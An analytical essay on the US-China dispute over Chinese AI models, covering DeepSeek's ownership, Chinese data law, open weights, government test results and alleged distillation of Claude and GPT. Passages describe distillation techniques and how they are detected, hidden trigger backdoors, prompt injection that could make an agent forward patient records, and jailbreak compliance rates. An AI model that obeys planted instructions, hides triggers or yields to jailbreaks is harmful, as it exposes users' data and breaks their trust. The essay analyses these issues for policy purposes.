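Most of the Chinese reactions that month were to Washington. The analyst Ma Jihua said in the Global Times that the United States wanted to preserve its dominance and outsized monopoly profits. The trade researcher Zhou Mi thought a ban would be hard to enforce because American companies also benefit from Chinese models.

The Commerce Ministry published its "AI hegemony" statement on July 27, hours before Amodei's post. It cited large American companies that considered distillation a common technique, as well as the start-ups that opposed a ban, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). If the ministry meant the signatories of Huang's letter, it omitted that they had also called unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern. The ministry added that many American AI companies had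 distilled Chinese models, but named none.

Amodei's denial seems to have changed few minds. In mid-September the Global Times was still citing the accusation that he wanted to stop open source.

Washington acted against the models' makers but did not ban the models. In October it published an order from late July that barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. China's Commerce Ministry called the order an abuse of administrative power to suppress Chinese companies, and also condemned recent sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). One of Axios' sources had predicted in July that procurement rules and entity-list threats would have the effect of a ban in a "slower and more durable" way. No public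 evidence shows that either lab asked for the October order.

### Did OpenAI change its mind?

In March 2025 OpenAI wanted Chinese models out of some data centers. Sixteen months later it signed a letter against "premature restrictions on open models", and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". The two texts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest.

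Lehane had already called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and wanted open American models to be available in other countries. In August 2025 OpenAI released its own open-weight models, which Altman presented as part of an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values" (Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025)). Huang also argues for American leadership in his letter, which, as Shepard (2026) pointed out, doesn't mention China or Moonshot, so OpenAI could sign it and still want to keep DeepSeek out of a sensitive data center in Germany.

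The tone had still changed, and so had OpenAI's interests. In 2025 OpenAI asked for rules that would mostly bind other companies. By July 2026 the government had shown that it would also decide when American models could go on sale. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspected that OpenAI now feared officials choosing which models a company may offer, and reported that the company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Commercial interest explains both of OpenAI's positions fairly well. It explains Anthropic's less well, since Anthropic had suffered more from government control and still asked for mandatory testing.

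### The chip sellers and everyone else

Forlini did not fully believe any of the companies, because they all had money at stake. The table shows how a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have affected five of them.

| Company | Main interest | Likely effect of a ban | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Selling chips to anyone who runs models | Fewer customers | Led the letter |
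| Replit | Selling software built on other companies' models | Higher costs | Signed |
| Google | Selling access to closed models, while also releasing open ones | Less competition | Signed after first abstaining |
| OpenAI | Selling access to closed models | Less competition, but more government control | Signed after first abstaining |
| Anthropic | Selling access to closed models | Less competition | Did not sign, opposed a ban |

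Nvidia gains from open models because people who download them need chips to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic also want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so Nvidia has reason to look for other customers.

Nvidia has a more immediate stake in export controls than Anthropic, which gains only indirectly, if a chip shortage weakens its competitors. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang personally lobbied President Trump in 2025 to allow sales of the H20, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. That argument may be right, but Nvidia was also defending its own sales when it dismissed Anthropic's smuggling claims as "tall tales".

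### When motives matter

When readers can check an argument themselves, the motive behind it doesn't tell them whether it is sound. Critics can test Amodei's case for chip controls against production figures and the performance of Chinese models, and his shares in Anthropic don't affect the result.

A company's commercial interest matters more when people have to take its word for something. Suppose Anthropic announces that a Chinese lab has distilled Claude through thousands of fake accounts, and only Anthropic can see the records. Someone with no idea whether to believe this starts at 50 percent. Assume the company would announce a true claim nine times out of ten. If the claim is false, a company with nothing to gain might still announce it by mistake one time in ten, while one that stands to profit might do so three times in ten, because it checks less carefully when it likes the answer.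 The announcement would then raise that person's confidence to 90 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

If the company has nothing to gain, its announcement raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. If it stands to profit, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but in general a profit motive makes the announcement weaker evidence for the claim, not evidence against it. The announcement is worthless as evidence only if the company would be just as likely to make it when the claim was false. Confirmation from someone who has seen the records and has no stake in the answer would restore most of the lost confidence.

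The labs' motives matter most when judging their promises, because nobody can check in advance whether they will keep them. Their safety case depends on their using a longer lead over China to slow down. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kahn, but that was a response to an accident. Slowing down for months, with customers waiting and nothing visibly wrong, would be much more expensive. Amodei may fully intend to do it, but once Anthropic sells shares to the public, he will also have to explain the lost revenue to investors who may have bought them for reasons other than safety.

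## Whether the labs' claims about Chinese companies were true

The labs supported their requests by claiming that the Chinese state controls companies such as DeepSeek and that these companies copy American models through distillation. Outsiders can check much of the first claim, but for the second they mostly depend on the labs' own records.

### Who owns and directs DeepSeek

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-controlled" in OpenAI's March 2025 submission. If he meant state-owned, he was wrong. The company's founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly all of it and had turned down outside money for years, according to Fortune (2026).

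State investors bought into DeepSeek in 2026, but on a smaller scale than the first reports suggested. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that when the company's first funding round closed in June, the largest investor was Liang himself, with about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. Fortune had named a government chip fund as the lead investor. The company was then worth about 400 billion yuan, so the other investors bought about 7.5 percent of it. They had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, though Reuters could not verify those terms. The exception was a state AI fund, which kept its voting rights and put in about $150 million, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek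 Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. That would be about a quarter of one percent of the company at that valuation.

Chinese state funds have sometimes taken 1 percent of an internet company along with a seat on its board, so a small stake can bring more influence than its size suggests. Powerful state-backed institutions also joined a later funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. But DeepSeek had received none of this money when Lehane wrote.

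He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized", without giving an amount or a source. According to CyberScoop, a House committee found a month later that the company belonged to a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou. Companies in such zones, in China and elsewhere, often get cheap premises or tax breaks. That makes a subsidy plausible, but membership doesn't show that DeepSeek received one.

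There is better evidence that officials restrict what DeepSeek can do, though none of it shows that they choose its research projects. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reports that, around the time of Lehane's submission, DeepSeek's executives stopped some researchers from traveling abroad freely, and the government of Zhejiang province began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. By May 2026 leading engineers at other private AI companies were also handing their passports to their employers, though The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* notes that it was often unclear whether this was company policy or government guidance. China's 2023 rules for public AI services also require their output to reflect "core socialist values".

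American politicians often point to military use as further proof of state direction. In a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published in January, its chairman, John Moolenaar, cited procurement records showing that Chinese military hospitals and mobilization offices had begun using DeepSeek's models. But anyone, including a military hospital, can download open weights without asking DeepSeek. The records would be evidence of state direction if they showed DeepSeek's staff building systems for the army.

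### What Chinese law requires

Only Lehane's claims about the law were well supported. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, organizations must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first follow "strict" approval procedures, but the state itself grants the approval.

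In February 2025, after several governments restricted DeepSeek's app, China's Foreign Ministry said that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This does not contradict what Lehane wrote. The ministry ruled out only illegal demands, and DeepSeek would be obeying the law if it handed over a user's records that state security officers requested under Article 35.

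American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, so a Chinese reader may reasonably ask why only one country's laws count as a threat. The main difference is that American companies can challenge their government in court, while it is hard to imagine DeepSeek suing the Ministry of State Security. Anthropic sued the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation and won one of the two cases, at least for a while.

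Calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" was therefore an overstatement. It is legally exposed to state demands, but so is every company in China, because the same articles bind them all. Lehane went further when he wrote that DeepSeek uses people's data to train better systems "for the CCP's use", and he offered no evidence that this had happened.

### The app and the downloaded weights

Whether this matters to users depends on how they run the model. DeepSeek's app sends every question to the company's servers, where DeepSeek can keep it along with any uploaded files and details of the account and device. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but DeepSeek still has to read the question to answer it. Moolenaar added that the traffic runs through infrastructure tied to a company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company.

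The downloaded weights are a file of numbers, hundreds of gigabytes in the case of R1. A separate program, which the user chooses, loads them, combines them with numbers that represent the question, and turns the result into text. The weights cannot contact DeepSeek on their own. A German hospital could run R1 on machines with no internet connection, and no Chinese law would help the Chinese government get the patient records. The hospital could also use R1 through an American cloud provider, and the data would then go to that provider instead of DeepSeek.

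The remaining risk comes from what the model writes or does. A developer could train it to behave normally until a certain phrase appears. Nobody can yet find such a trigger by inspecting a model's billions of weights, the way a programmer can check ordinary software by reading its source code, so testers have to try many prompts and may never hit the right one. The risk grows when the model works as an agent. If the hospital lets R1 read and send email, a hostile message could cause it to forward records, even though R1 runs on the hospital's own machines.

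In the best-known test of downloaded weights, the security company CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computers in November 2025 and asked it to write code. According to Moolenaar's letter, CrowdStrike found that severe security flaws were up to 50 percent more likely when prompts mentioned topics the Communist Party considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. The increase is relative, so if 20 programs in 100 had such flaws without the sensitive words, up to 30 would have them with the words.

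CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. Someone at DeepSeek might have intended the result, or training a model to treat certain words as problematic might also affect unrelated work that contains them. Moolenaar acknowledged this uncertainty, but then wrote that the result showed an AI changing its output when it identifies a user as an enemy of the Party, which suggests a purpose CrowdStrike had not found. He also asked the Commerce Department for rules covering Chinese models in general, naming Alibaba and Tencent, although the test he cited covered only one DeepSeek model.

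### What the official tests found

In its submission, OpenAI suggested that the US government test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published the results of such a test later in 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones, including GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

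BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker, and in simulations they sent phishing messages and stole data. DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. One American model also matched DeepSeek's best at a cost 35 percent lower on average, which weakens the common assumption that Chinese models are always cheaper.

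These weaknesses are in the model itself, so they remain when a user runs it on their own machine. They support Lehane's claim that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explain how to commit identity fraud and similar crimes. He took this as a sign that the Communist Party regards the theft of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", but a small company that had spent little time on safeguards would get the same scores. Poor resistance to hijacking is a reason to be careful with a model, but it is not a back door.

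CAISI, which ran the tests, also had a side in the dispute. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and the headline of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is not neutral. But DeepSeek published its weights, so anyone who doubts the figures, including a researcher in Beijing, can download the same models and repeat the tests. NIST's 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 reveal little about whether the safeguards have improved, because the published results mostly cover the models' capabilities.

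### How distillation works and how a provider notices it

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It could send Claude 100,000 bug reports, save the answers and train its own model to produce the same fix from each report. It could also have Claude score its model's attempts at a problem against a list of criteria, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well.

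The model's reasoning is harder to get, because companies often hide much of what a model writes before its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by showing Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it is still useful for training.

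A single prompt isn't enough to identify someone distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send synchronized traffic.

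Identifying the lab behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic said it compared internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that the data behind others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The Chinese labs often bought access through resellers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The number of accounts is therefore a better measure of the size of the resellers' networks than of any one lab's effort. Anthropic also had to decide which exchanges belonged to which buyer, and outsiders cannot check how well it did so.

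### The accusations of 2026

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI made its main accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House China committee. It said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reaching its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs. The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or exchanges.

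Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory. The table draws on Caixin Global and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* for Anthropic's figures and the agencies' allegations.

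| Company | Anthropic's count | The agencies' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, including Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Extracting reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code |
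| Alibaba | About 25,000 accounts | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | None | Extracting reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | None | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

DeepSeek, the company the American labs talked about most, accounted for 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February, less than 1 percent of the total. That number could still matter if the examples were good, because DeepSeek has said it used about 800,000 examples in one of R1's training stages. But by Anthropic's figures, MiniMax, which is rarely in the news, was a far bigger problem.

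People working for Chinese labs almost certainly queried American models in bulk through disguised accounts. Several companies have reported the practice. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. These reports are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other labs and the authorities. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation. Still, they could all be wrong about the basic practice only through a remarkable coincidence or a conspiracy that included Google and Microsoft.

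The counts and the attribution to each company are harder to verify. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a summary, without the account records. It has understandable reasons to withhold the records, since they contain customers' data and distillers would learn from them what to avoid. An outside auditor could examine them in confidence, as could a Chinese expert whom both sides trusted, if one exists.

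### Where the accusers went too far

Anthropic also claimed that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Nobody can tell from the number of exchanges whether this is true. Measuring how much distillation helped Kimi would require training it twice, with and without Claude's answers, and comparing the results. Only Moonshot could run that comparison, and it has no reason to do so.

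The agencies went further and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build AI. That is a strong claim, because these labs also design their own architectures, write their own software for running chips, and publish methods that American labs study. The agencies were far more careful about the government's role. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which means that Beijing probably knew about them, a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

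They also criticized DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure for leaving out the cost of data obtained by distillation. It probably does leave that out, but as Amodei had pointed out in 2025, the figure covers only one training run. In his letter, Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's internal reporting that V3 needed 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. Nvidia may simply have copied DeepSeek's number of hours. If DeepSeek did use distilled data, that number could still be correct, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have unwillingly paid part of the cost of making the data.

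### Beijing's denial

China's government has rejected every version of the accusation. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry gave reasons to doubt the claims in July, when American officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the spokesperson argued that the Chinese models had come out very soon after the American ones and led them in some skills, such as coding the visible parts of websites. Both points are relevant, since a model that outperforms the one it was distilled from at some skill must have gained that advantage from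 other data or further training. But a lab can use distilled data for one late stage of training and do the rest itself. A short interval does not rule that out either, if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that China's Ministry of Commerce denied the distillation but also called distillation widespread. The two statements are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distill models in ways it considers normal. Its reply to the September advisory fits this reading more easily. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the spokesperson said that claims of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law,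 and defended distillation as a neutral method by which models learn from one another. The spokesperson did not say that no Chinese company had trained on Claude's answers, and did not mention the fake accounts. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

There is little dispute about distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. In August Meta released an open model and advertised its use of distillation, according to Caixin Global. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, praised "legitimate AI distillation" and condemned covert copying in the same statement. The two governments disagree about whether a company may distill a model whose owner has forbidden it.

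### Who owns an answer

The legal part of China's reply is stronger than the factual part. Copyright protects computer code, and a company that keeps its weights secret can sue a thief for stealing trade secrets, but a model's answers are harder to protect. American copyright law requires a human author, so it doesn't cover a paragraph that Claude wrote by itself. Even where copyright might apply, the labs' terms generally give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. An answer that a company sells to millions of people is also unlikely to count as a trade secret, although a model's hidden reasoning might.

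An expert on intellectual property compliance in China told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to act on. That explanation fits the facts, but there are other possible reasons. A lawsuit would force Anthropic to show its records in court, and it would have difficulty collecting damages from a company in Beijing.

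The labs' best legal claim is breach of contract. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese labs breached its regional restrictions and its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, though Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as a violation of "corporate law". Opening accounts under false names may also be fraud, regardless of who owns Claude's answers. The Commerce Ministry's objection to the phrase "theft of intellectual property", which American officials use freely, therefore has some merit, but the ministry goes too far in saying that the complaints have no legal basis.

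Chinese critics allege a double standard. The ministry, for example, points out that American companies distill Chinese models. They do, but DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic forbids distilling its models.

The "thief crying thief" charge, that the labs trained their own models on other people's writing mostly without asking, is much harder to answer. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train Claude on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle. In its submission, OpenAI asked the government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted work and also complained that China doesn't respect intellectual property. A novelist could fairly ask why AI companies may train on her book without permission if others may not train on ChatGPT's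 output.

The labs can reply that they did not use fake accounts to get the books they trained on, and that a distilled model competes directly with the original. Novelists may find the second argument unpersuasive, because chatbots also compete with them when readers ask for stories. Even if the labs are hypocritical, that would not make their accusation against the Chinese companies false.

### True claims and larger remedies

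A company can also make a true claim for commercial reasons, or use it to justify a demand that the claim doesn't support. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for chip controls, reasoning that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. The distiller does need chips to train on the answers, but Anthropic's chips produce those answers, and Amodei wrote in July that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Labs use distillation partly because it saves chips, so chip controls are poorly suited to limiting it.

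Other remedies fit the evidence more closely. China's data laws are a good reason to keep DeepSeek's app off government phones, but not to stop a hospital from running the weights offline. Labs can respond to fake accounts with better identity checks, which Anthropic said it had introduced for the education, research and start-up programs that distillers exploited most. Sanctions that cut American customers off from Kimi would punish Moonshot and might deter others, but they would also remove a cheap competitor to Claude.

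In the September advisory, the agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that any customer wrongly suspected would be paying for worse answers with no way to find out.
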